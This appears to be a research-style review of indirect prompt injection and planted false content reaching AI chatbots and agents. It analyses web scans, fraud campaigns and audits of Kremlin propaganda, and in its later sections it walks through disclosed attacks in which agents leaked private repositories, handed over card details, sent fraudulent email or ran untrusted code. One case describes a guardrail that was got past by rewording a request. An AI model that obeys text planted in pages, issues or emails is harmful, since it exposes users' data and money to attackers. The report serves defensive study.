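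Google's threat-intelligence team searched several of the archive's monthly snapshots, which hold two to three billion pages each. The team published its post on 23 April, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues ran the other scan, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They analysed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) from October 2025. They also ran targeted searches for more examples in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

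### Telling instructions from articles about them

A simple text search for malicious instructions mostly finds harmless pages. Most of Google's early matches were papers, blog posts and teaching material in which security researchers quoted such instructions, so Google filtered in three steps. A program first searched for common wordings. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it fit the document around it. Finally, people reviewed the results.

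Using a model to separate planted instructions from quoted ones makes sense because a quotation in a security article fits its surroundings, while a planted instruction usually has nothing to do with the rest of the page. But the model has to read the suspicious text to classify it, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that an injection may also manipulate a model used as a detector. Google does not report how many pages each step removed or how often Gemini was wrong.

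Khodayari and colleagues also began by searching for known wordings. They found 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 of them as real instructions, on 11,722 pages. About half of the matches were false positives, so a security company that publishes raw match counts could make the problem look twice as large as it is.

### Prevalence

Dividing 11,722 pages by 1.2 billion addresses would give a misleading rate, because 2,046 of those pages came from Censys and Shodan. Common Crawl alone supplied 9,676 pages:

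9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008,

or about eight pages per million (one in 124,000). These pages were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, which is one host in 87,000. An affected host had 34 affected pages on average, so some owners had evidently put instructions on many pages of the same site.

Khodayari and colleagues also grouped instructions that shared most of their words and found 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95% of all instances. They suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these few templates. However, a search for known wordings will find many copies of those wordings, so instructions across the web may be more varied than those in the sample.

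Most of the instructions (78.4%) were in the sites' own content, so the people who placed them did not have to get past anyone else's moderators. Another 20.1% were in content hosted on third-party platforms, and only 1.4% were in user interactions. The instructions are therefore mostly unlike the forum posts in the Cornell Tech simulation, though Common Crawl's thin coverage of social platforms probably lowers the last two shares.

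### Why a low rate does not settle the risk

The risk depends on how often AI systems retrieve the affected pages. Let A be the set of affected pages and w(i) the chance that a system retrieves page i for a given question. The expected number of affected pages that reach the system is then

Σ w(i), summed over all pages i in A.

Estimating from the prevalence rate how often a system retrieves an affected page assumes that every page is equally likely to be retrieved. Chen and Koudas recorded an average of 26 pages per question for ChatGPT. A system that picked that many pages at random would retrieve an affected page in about one question in 4,800.

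Search engines return some pages much more often than others. In the Cornell Tech study, one forum page came back for 48% of the questions on its topic. An instruction on that page would have reached the system for nearly half of those questions, while adding less than one in a billion to the prevalence rate. Thousands of affected pages would have no effect through search if no search returned them.

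Khodayari and colleagues found that affected pages were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000. This is indirect evidence that a system that favours popular sites would retrieve fewer affected pages than if it chose pages at random. But sites about job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had higher rates even in some of the more popular ranks, so the risk may be greater for questions on those subjects. Neither team measured how often AI systems retrieve the affected pages.

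Instructions on a retrieved page may also fail to reach the model. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page or the server's response that browsers do not display. A pipeline would pass these to the model if it forwarded everything it downloaded, but not if it forwarded only the displayed text.

### Motives

Google sorted its findings into six categories:

- **Pranks** try to make an assistant behave oddly, for example by changing its tone.
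- **Helpful guidance** asks it to add relevant context to a summary.
- **Search optimisation** tries to make it promote a business.
- **Deterrence** tries to keep AI agents from reading the site, in one case by wasting their resources.
- **Exfiltration** tries to steal data.
- **Destruction** tries to delete files on the user's computer.

The team labelled only the last two as malicious, and found little sophistication in either. Most of the destructive examples seemed to come from individual site owners experimenting or joking. The team saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

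Khodayari and colleagues used software to group instructions with similar meanings rather than starting from a fixed list of categories. Two researchers then reviewed the groups independently and gave each group one or more labels. The shares below add up to more than 100% because an instruction could have several labels.

| Motive | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
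| Protecting data from reuse | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Data theft | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The paper classes disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the sample must appear in both rows (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). Most disruptive instructions are requests for nonsense or excessive output, and many of the people who wrote them probably just wanted to repel scrapers, the programs that copy a site's content in bulk. The host counts also reflect the targeted searches more than the web at large, since Common Crawl supplied only 285 of the hosts.

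Promotional instructions matter most for AI search, because they mainly target systems that search and summarise. All 542 instructions that demanded a citation came from two hosts, and the 1,040 that promoted content or products came from 35 hosts. Even if every page with a promotional instruction had come from Common Crawl, promotion would affect only about one page in a million.

### The 32% rise

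Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. It gives no counts, so the number of detections could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. If the detections were independent, a rise of this size could easily be due to chance if the first snapshot contained fewer than about 90 of them. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

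Press accounts differ on which kinds of instructions increased. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* counts only data theft and destruction as malicious, which matches the labels in Google's post. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also includes search manipulation and attempts to block AI agents. Under the narrower definition, the increase was in a small group of instructions. The closest equivalents in the data of Khodayari and colleagues are 157 destructive commands and 13 attempts at data theft, together about 1% of the sample. A 32% increase would add about 54 instructions to those 170.

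Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated, because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work. This is plausible, but a comparison of two points in time is weak evidence of a trend.

Khodayari and colleagues also studied change over time by checking older Internet Archive copies of the affected Common Crawl pages from October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from each period, 93% already had an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. The researchers conclude that the instructions are highly durable.

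That conclusion is too strong, because the method starts with instructions that were still online and leaves out any that their authors had already removed. In a separate check, the researchers revisited pages in January 2026 to see which instructions were visible, and about 34% of those in the pages' ordinary elements were gone. Some sites may have shown their automated browser a different page, although they also checked by hand. Many instructions last for a year or more, but a new one may disappear much sooner than the archive figures imply.

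### Whether models obey the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct instructions from their sample and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each page came in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

Models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text, but in no more than 1.1% with any other format. The researchers attribute this to plain text removing the structural signs that an instruction was hidden, so it looks like ordinary content. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the instructions in 0.6% of runs and pointed them out in 25%.

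Some of the low rates reflect failed runs rather than resistance. When models were given the full server response, 25.8% of runs ended in an error because the input was too long. In six runs, the model flagged the instruction but followed it anyway.

The overall rate is low, but many of the instructions in the sample were jokes or protests that nobody had refined against a particular system, and a determined attacker could achieve a higher rate. The test also covered a single summary with no tools, so it didn't test how an agent that sends email or makes payments would respond.

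### Evidence from security companies

Security companies see attacks through their own products and investigations, so their samples differ from the academic scan's. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, lists the three most common aims in its data as irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). In the academic scan, destructive commands made up only 1% of the instructions. The company's data may lean towards suspicious sites, and the report doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentages.

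Unit 42 rates severity on four levels, from low to critical, according to the harm an instruction would do if it worked. A crude command to delete a database counts as critical even if no model would carry it out. Google treated similar commands as probable pranks. The ratings help a defender decide what an agent must never be able to do, but they don't measure how often harm occurs. Unit 42 found a scam page written to get approval from an AI advertising reviewer, but said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding in real use.

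Other companies report attempts to obtain money. According to Help Net Security, the security firm Forcepoint found instructions meant to make agents with payment functions send money through PayPal or to a donation page. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler found sites meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Forcepoint sees the reuse of templates across domains as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari's team also saw heavy reuse but no proof of coordination. Site owners copying a well-known joke would produce much the same pattern.

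Microsoft (2026) found clearer evidence of a commercial motive. Over 60 days, it reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 real companies. The links opened an AI assistant with a prompt already entered, meant to make the assistant favour the company in later conversations. This method works only if the user clicks the link, but it doesn't depend on search ranking, and a scan of page text could easily miss it. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

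IlSoftware.it's October 2026 report, *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, describes a scan by Signals Corps of 217 million server responses in a newer Common Crawl snapshot. Almost 8,000 sites sent technical information addressed to AI systems, but only some of it was clearly meant to manipulate them. The number can't be compared with the 285 hosts from a year earlier to show growth, because the two scans counted different things.

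The other report concerns software that developers add to AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components and flagged some as suspicious. Prompt injection or similar tampering appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools, and in 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are add-ons for agents. These percentages don't measure the risk of a component chosen at random, but they suggest that a scan of web pages misses places where an instruction could reach an agent with permissions an attacker could use.

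### What the scans miss

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has left social media for a separate study. A site can also show an instruction only to AI crawlers and a harmless page to everyone else, in which case Common Crawl would store the harmless page. An attacker with a specific target has good reason to do this, so the scans may be most likely to miss the most serious attacks.

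Khodayari and colleagues say their search does not cover images and can miss instructions that are indirect, disguised, in languages other than English or worded in unfamiliar ways. They therefore call their count a lower bound, which means the rate of eight pages per million is also a lower bound.

These scans miss false claims that contain no instruction, which is their largest omission for AI search. A page that praises a nonexistent product has no telltale wording for a program to match and no commands for a classifier to detect. Chen and colleagues found that false evidence misled models far more often than hidden instructions did. The 56 pages in the Abu Dhabi experiment relied on invented claims, so such a scan would probably have missed all of them.

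## Reported campaigns to plant false content

Scans for hidden instructions miss planted false claims. Evidence about these claims comes mostly from security companies, brand-protection firms, journalists and a few academics. These investigators start from suspicious pages or chatbot answers, and can rarely tell who wrote a page or how many people acted on an answer. Many of them sell a remedy for the problem they describe.

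### False support numbers

In September 2026, the security company Vigilance Security described a fraud campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. The fraudsters publish posts, reviews, PDF files and fake help pages that present their own phone numbers, email addresses or login pages as those of well-known companies. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, they use both sites that people tend to trust, such as those of public institutions, and forums, social networks and review pages. The same number then appears in several unrelated places, which looks like corroboration.

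The researchers phoned some of the numbers. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and that the conversation could then turn to payment card details. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* describes professional-sounding call centres that charge far more than the official fees. These calls are the strongest part of the evidence, because they show that fraudsters were using the numbers.

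The scale is less certain. Vigilance says that its detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks, and the researchers found tens of thousands of pages. IlSoftware.it notes that 374 is the company's own figure, not an independent count. The figure also covers only the brands that fraudsters impersonated, not how often AI systems returned the false content. The reports don't give the share of ordinary questions that produce a false number, so there is no rate to compare with the 1.7% of answers in which Netcraft found malicious links.

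Google and OpenAI both declined to treat the findings as a security flaw. According to Globes, Google classed misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for the programme that rewards people who report vulnerabilities. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Because of that variation, failing to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the problem is absent. If a false number appeared in one answer in 20, asking the question ten times would miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The variation also limits the researchers' evidence, which would be stronger with a count of how many attempts produced a false number.

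Vigilance infers that the fraudsters are targeting AI systems. The pages alone don't show whether this is right, because a false number also works on someone who finds it through an ordinary search. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted fake support numbers in Google Search for years. Graphika, a company that analyses online manipulation, found such numbers in searches for payment apps, where the scammers targeted people who wanted to report a fraud. Many of the Dark Sourcery pages could likewise target people using search, with AI answers as an extra source of callers.

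In an earlier report, Aurascape, which sells AI security products, makes a more specific case that spam pages target language models. It describes airline support pages laid out as short questions and answers, a format that language models can easily quote. Ordinary search engines can use that format too. The company's press release, published by AM 920 The Answer as *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*, reports that in several tests AI systems gave the airline's correct contact details while still drawing on the spam pages. Counting the spam pages among a system's sources would therefore overstate the number of harmful answers.

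Nobody knows how many people the campaign has defrauded. IlSoftware.it relays reports of stolen payment information, but they include no total. Deleting the pages may not end the losses. Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear daily and that archived copies can keep supplying the false details after a site removes them.

### Risky shops in shopping answers

Podqi, which sells intellectual-property protection to brands, looked for risky sites in the answers of AI services. In September 2026, working with Gauge, a company that analyses AI search, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. It collected three answers to every question, or 2,265 from each service. A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

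Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 web domains in the answers as risky, but only 351 of these were suspected fakes and the other 367 were dead, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Podqi included dead domains because anyone could buy one and open a fraudulent shop there. That is a reasonable concern for a brand owner, but a shopper who follows a link to a dead domain today only wastes time. Headlines tended to omit the distinction. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) calls the sites scams, as if all of them were working shops.

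Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a risky site in order to warn about it, but only 9% of the answers with a risky site did so. Another 57% presented the site as a place to shop, and 34% listed it without comment. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* puts the share with a warning at 24% for ChatGPT and 2% for Perplexity. That works out to a risky site shown without any warning in about 6% of all ChatGPT answers and nearly 15% of all Perplexity answers. A warning could also be of little use. In an answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that copies were common on discount marketplaces, then cited a dead domain as its source.

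The type of question mattered about as much as the choice of service. Answers to questions about regional websites included a risky site 16% of the time, compared with 6% for questions about where to buy. Some of the regional answers involved roughly 40 brands that have no local shops. In these cases there is no genuine page to compete with a false one, and a web address that combines the brand's name with a country's looks like what the user wanted. This is a small commercial version of a data void. Risky sites appeared about half as often in answers about large brands, which have more genuine pages.

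The rates do not estimate what happens to shoppers in general, because Podqi wrote the questions and chose the brands, which included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. Clubic adds that Podqi used different AI models to classify the sites in the two rounds of testing. Podqi also has an interest in showing that brands need protection, and Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports that one of the brands, Madhappy, is its client. Still, an earlier test found a similar problem. In July 2026, a firm called Searchable published a test of more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Of the answers that contained web addresses, about one in 15 pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. The rate was 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. Perplexity also did worst in Podqi's test, but there ChatGPT did worse than Gemini.

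The Podqi test shows exposure to fake shops, but it does not show that the shops targeted AI systems. Fake shops have always needed visitors from search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web can pick one up even if the shop's owner never thought about chatbots. An abandoned domain has no owner trying to deceive anyone. To show targeting, Podqi would have needed evidence from the sites themselves, such as pages that suit a model better than a human visitor, or a record of the owners' plans. The test also recorded no purchases, so it does not show whether anyone was defrauded.

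A smaller case from June 2026 shows how easily people assume that fake content in an AI answer was planted to influence AI. Ask Silver, a British scam-checking service, found two fake copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's online shop among the sources of a ChatGPT answer. OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, the scammers had taken advantage of the brand's disappearance as an independent retailer, and researchers suspected "AI poisoning". But with the real shop gone, a convincing copy could have reached the top of the results without any special effort to influence AI.

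### The Pravda network and the claim of flooding

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, the network was publishing at a rate of more than three million articles a year in early 2025. This volume, along with the sites' small human readership, led researchers to suspect that the network was flooding the web so that chatbots would absorb its claims. Lawfare calls this tactic by its common name, "LLM grooming".

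The term covers both training and retrieval. A citation is evidence only of retrieval, and a model could repeat a claim it learned in training without linking to the network.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites and sells its data to other businesses, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

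NewsGuard observed the answers directly, and some of them linked to the network's articles. It is an inference that the network caused the other false answers, because the same claims also circulated elsewhere. The network's purpose is also inferred, from its size and lack of readers. Mass publication could instead be meant to raise a claim in ordinary search results or give other propagandists something to cite. The audit did not measure how many people saw or believed the false answers.

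### The claim of scarcity

In a small academic audit of chatbots, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues instead found little evidence of grooming. They propose that chatbots refer to pro-Kremlin sites mainly when credible sources have published little on the subject.

The researchers compare their numbers with NewsGuard's in an Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. In their audit, 5% of answers contained false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them. The references were concentrated in answers to questions about subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The audit included questions taken from NewsGuard. One of these, on whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, produced no references to Pravda domains, according to an appendix that breaks down the references by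 prompt type.

The researchers argue that a user will meet the network's claims in this way only if the user asks about an obscure subject in specific terms, credible outlets have ignored that subject, and the chatbot lacks safeguards that push doubtful sources down. Pulse Z also quotes their warning that indiscriminate alarm about disinformation can build support for repressive policies.

The audit by Alyukov and colleagues also has limits. They let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, as it would for an ordinary user. A chatbot that answers from memory cannot cite a Pravda site, so the 8% depends both on how often the chatbots searched and on how often they cited Pravda sites when they did. The systems are also old by now. In a supplementary comparison, Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o against its smaller version and Grok-2 against Grok-3, but used no more than 13 questions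 for either pair. A low success rate is also poor evidence about intent, since the network may be trying to influence chatbots and mostly failing.

### How the questions set the rate

The gap between 33% and 5% looks like a contradiction, but the two audits asked different things. One third of NewsGuard's prompts came from an imaginary propagandist. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to leading ones and 70% of answers to requests for propaganda. These numbers are invented. An audit with equal numbers of each would report

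(5 + 25 + 70) / 3 ≈ 33%,

while an audit with only neutral questions would report 5% for the same chatbot. This doesn't prove that wording explains the whole gap, since the two audits also differed in subjects and models. It does show that the headline figures could both be accurate.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reported a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. The test used 300 queries in five languages and found sources linked to the Russian state in 18% of responses. The share was just over 10% for neutral queries and almost 25% for queries designed to draw out pro-Russian views. The higher figure partly reflects what the queries requested, since someone who asks for one side's arguments may reasonably be shown that side's media.

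The choice of subject has a similar effect. If an auditor draws questions from a list of the network's own false claims, many will concern stories that no reliable outlet has reported, because a fabricated event gets no genuine coverage until somebody debunks it. These questions test how a chatbot handles a hard case. Few such stories come up in the questions people commonly ask, so an audit based on those comes closer to measuring a user's ordinary risk.

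### A 2026 audit

In a newer test, the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to see how chatbots handled 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, and did not ask the chatbots to write propaganda. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web access on. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

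NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that met only some of these conditions as "muddled" and counted them as failures too. Meta AI, for example, wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine, then noted in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The remaining quarter therefore includes answers that gave readers some reason to doubt the claim.

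| Audit | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims in neutral, leading and hostile wording | Answers that repeat the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A small set, including some from NewsGuard | Answers that repeat a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same set | Answers that refer to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 queries, from neutral to hostile | Answers with sources linked to the Russian state | 18% |
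| NPR | 15 false narratives in neutral and leading wording | Answers that do not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |

These rows can't establish a trend, because the questions and definitions change along with the date. NPR's result is also sensitive to individual narratives because it tested so few. Six chatbots answered two questions on each, so a single narrative that fooled all six both times would account for 12 of the 180 answers, or nearly 7%.

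Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. Google is right that the rate doesn't describe a typical user's experience, but NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which gives a fairer comparison. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Even by this lenient measure, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots did when NPR counted only answers that never challenged the claim. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims. Bing's failed to debunk most of them, although Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

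For the most part, chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. This fits the simple explanation that the AI systems pick up these sites from web search. If propagandists had found a separate way to influence AI systems, we would expect a higher rate. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its answers that debunked the claim. The sources may have misled the model, or a lack of better sources may have caused both the failures and the citations.

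### Flooding and scarcity together

Riddle, an online publication about Russia, argues that the scarcity finding does not contradict NewsGuard's, because propaganda does best where reliable information is missing. Simple arithmetic supports this. Let b be the number of hostile pages that match a question and g the number of reliable ones, and suppose a search system is w times as likely to pick a given reliable page as a given hostile one. The hostile share of what it picks is roughly

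b / (b + w·g).

With an invented value of w = 20, the shares are as follows.

| | No reliable pages | 1 reliable page | 10 reliable pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile pages | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| 100 hostile pages | 100% | 83% | 33% |

In both rows, hostile pages do best where reliable ones are scarce, the pattern Alyukov and colleagues found, though flooding raises the hostile share wherever a reliable page exists. Either explanation would therefore predict a concentration of Pravda references in poorly covered subjects. But where there are no reliable pages, the extra 90 pages add nothing, and the Abu Dhabi experiment showed that a single page can be enough. Search engines that filter out near-identical articles would weaken a flood further, since much of the network's output is republished.

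A study could separate the two effects by comparing subjects with similar reliable coverage but very different numbers of hostile pages. The closest evidence is a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and colleagues. NPR reports that it found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, so both quantities in the formula seem to matter. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers on these claims.

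## Agents that read platforms, repositories and messages

In the campaigns investigators have reported, the false text usually reached chatbots through web search. An AI agent that reads a forum thread, bug report or inbox as part of its task can encounter hostile text there even if that text does not rank in search results. The agent may also have access to private data and be able to send messages, publish files or run commands.

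### Exposure without a search ranking

Sometimes a user points the agent at the text, for example by asking for a summary of the open page. In other cases an event starts the agent without a user's request. This is common on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Members of the public can file reports (issues) and propose changes (pull requests) there. According to *GitInject* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a ready-made GitHub workflow that runs an agent in response to such events. These agents must read text from strangers to do their work.

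For a hidden instruction, the chain from publication to effect becomes shorter:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(follows | read) × P(permitted | follows)

The last factor is the chance that the agent's permissions allow the action. In the invented web search example, the overall probability could not exceed 5% because the search service had only a 5% chance of returning the page. But an agent that processes every new issue has a P(read) close to 1, so safety depends on the other two factors.

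### Disclosed demonstrations

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack on Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. The hostile text was in a comment on a public forum, where any member could have written it. When the user clicked a button to summarise the page, Comet disclosed enough information for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account, with no further action by the user. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but this protection doesn't help when an agent visits both sites with the user's logins.

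Perplexity's first fix, issued two days after Brave's report in July 2025, was incomplete. The problem appeared to be fixed on 13 August. Chaikin and Sahib published their account a week later, then found that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed another flaw in Comet and one in a second AI browser, Fellou.

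Text planted in a code repository can expose private data in a similar way. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that used hostile text in an issue on a public repository, where anyone with a GitHub account could file one. When the owner asked an agent based on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the owner's private repositories and published details from them, including the owner's salary, in a public pull request. The owner and the repositories were set up for the demonstration.

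By default, the agent's software asks the user to approve each action, but Invariant Labs notes that many users switch to automatic approval. The company, which sells security tools for agents, argues that GitHub could not fix the problem alone, because the server worked as intended and the agent combined instructions from a public source with access to private data. GitHub (2025) later added a scan for passwords and similar secrets in agents' exchanges with public repositories. The scan closes one route for leaks but would probably miss other private information, such as a salary.

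Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested Anthropic's Computer Use agent with posts on a large public forum where any member could write. The posts led to a website that the researchers controlled. The user made an ordinary request, such as finding a product or installing a program for private browsing. Once the agent had reached a post, each of three attacks succeeded in 10 of 10 trials. The agent gave away card details in the first, downloaded and ran an unknown file in the second, and sent a fraudulent email to the user's contact in the third. The paper reports no fix from Anthropic.

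Ten successes in ten trials would still occur about one time in 20 if the true rate were 74%. The counts also don't measure how likely an agent is to find the post, which still depended on search in this case. For the card test, the researchers created a small data void by inventing an obscure refrigerator, so that their posts would be easy to find without disturbing real shoppers.

When Li and colleagues gave the agent the malicious link directly, the card theft failed in all 10 trials. They conclude that the agent trusted the site because a well-known forum had led to it. That is plausible, but only the forum post included an instruction to continue on the site, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the forum's reputation from the effect of the instruction.

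The most recent GitHub case required no request from a user. Levi's *GitLost* reported in July 2026 that an agent in GitHub's new Agentic Workflows had posted a file from a private repository in a public comment. An issue that anyone could have opened caused the leak. An automated step assigned the issue, which started the agent, and the agent had permission to read other repositories in the organisation. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that the file was a README, which introduces a project, so the demonstration did not expose passwords or customer records.

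GitHub had a guardrail against such leaks, but Levi got past it by rewording the request. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not added the documentation warning proposed by Levi's employer, Noma Security. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more of the blame on the workflow's broad permissions, and points out that GitHub's guidance already advised giving agents as little access as possible. Both accounts can be right, because the attack needed both a permissive setup and a model that followed the text. None of these reports counts how many organisations use such a setup.

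Email is another channel that outsiders can write to. In a 2026 test, the security firm Salt Labs emailed an account connected to Manus, a general-purpose agent. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus recognised a plain hidden instruction and warned the user, but when the instruction was disguised, it ran the harmless test code on its server before warning the user. Meta has since patched the flaw through its bug-bounty programme, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*.

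All five cases show that an attack was possible against a particular product at a particular time. The researchers chose the text, the account and the permissions, so the cases don't show how often users encounter such attacks.

### Four properties of a channel

The table compares the channels by who can write to them, how soon an agent reads the text, who might remove it before then, and what the agent can do after reading it. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a particular product may differ.

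| Channel | Who can write | When the agent reads it | Who might stop it first | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Anyone who can publish a page | After a search engine indexes and returns the page | Site moderators and search spam filters | Usually just write an answer |
| Forum page in an AI browser | Any member | When a user asks about the page | Forum moderators | Act on sites where the user is logged in |
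| Repository issue, read on request | Anyone with an account | When the owner asks about issues | The project's maintainers | Read private code and publish text |
| Repository issue, read automatically | Anyone with an account | When an event starts the workflow, often at once | Usually nobody | Add labels, comment or run commands |
| Email | Anyone with the address | When the agent next checks the inbox | Spam filters | Read and send mail, use connected services |
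| Group chat | Members of the chat | When the agent processes new messages | Other members | Use whatever tools its owner connected |

The timing determines how much moderation can help. Suppose agents open a page at random times, v times a day on average, and moderators remove hostile posts at random at an average rate of r a day. The chance that an agent reads a post before its removal is

v / (v + r).

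In a hypothetical case where moderators take a day on average to remove a poisoned post, an agent that visits once a week would read the post before it is removed 12.5% of the time, and one that visits every hour would do so 96% of the time. If a new post automatically triggers the agent, moderators have no time to remove the post before the agent reads it, unless someone must approve the run.

Moderators may also see different text from what agents read. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, so a maintainer can read an issue carefully and miss malicious text hidden in one. Many agents receive the raw text, including those comments.

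The fourth property depends on what users connect to the agent. TechRadar cites a survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to email and 20% to financial accounts. A hostile email that is harmless when an agent can only summarise messages could cost the user money if the agent can also make payments.

The agent's software may also treat some channels as more trustworthy than others. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks by channel, attacks through group chat succeeded against every model tested. Attacks through email succeeded in 2–20% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks through shared code snippets succeeded in 20% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and never against the other four models. *LivePI* attributes the group chat result partly to how the agent handles chat messages, so changing the model alone might not make these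 attacks less successful. Even a channel that few people can write to can be dangerous if the agent treats each of them as its user.

### Attacks already present on GitHub

Microsoft (2026) reports real injection attempts in public repositories that use AI agents from several vendors. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how common such attempts are. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent would receive. They filtered the results automatically, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

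Of the 2,281 items confirmed to contain hidden text addressed to AI systems, 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million of the items searched. Two thirds were projects' notes to their own agents, for example to stop two agents from taking the same task. Most of the rest set rules for contributors' agents or configured a team's AI reviewer. A filter that treated all hidden text as hostile would misclassify 98% of these items.

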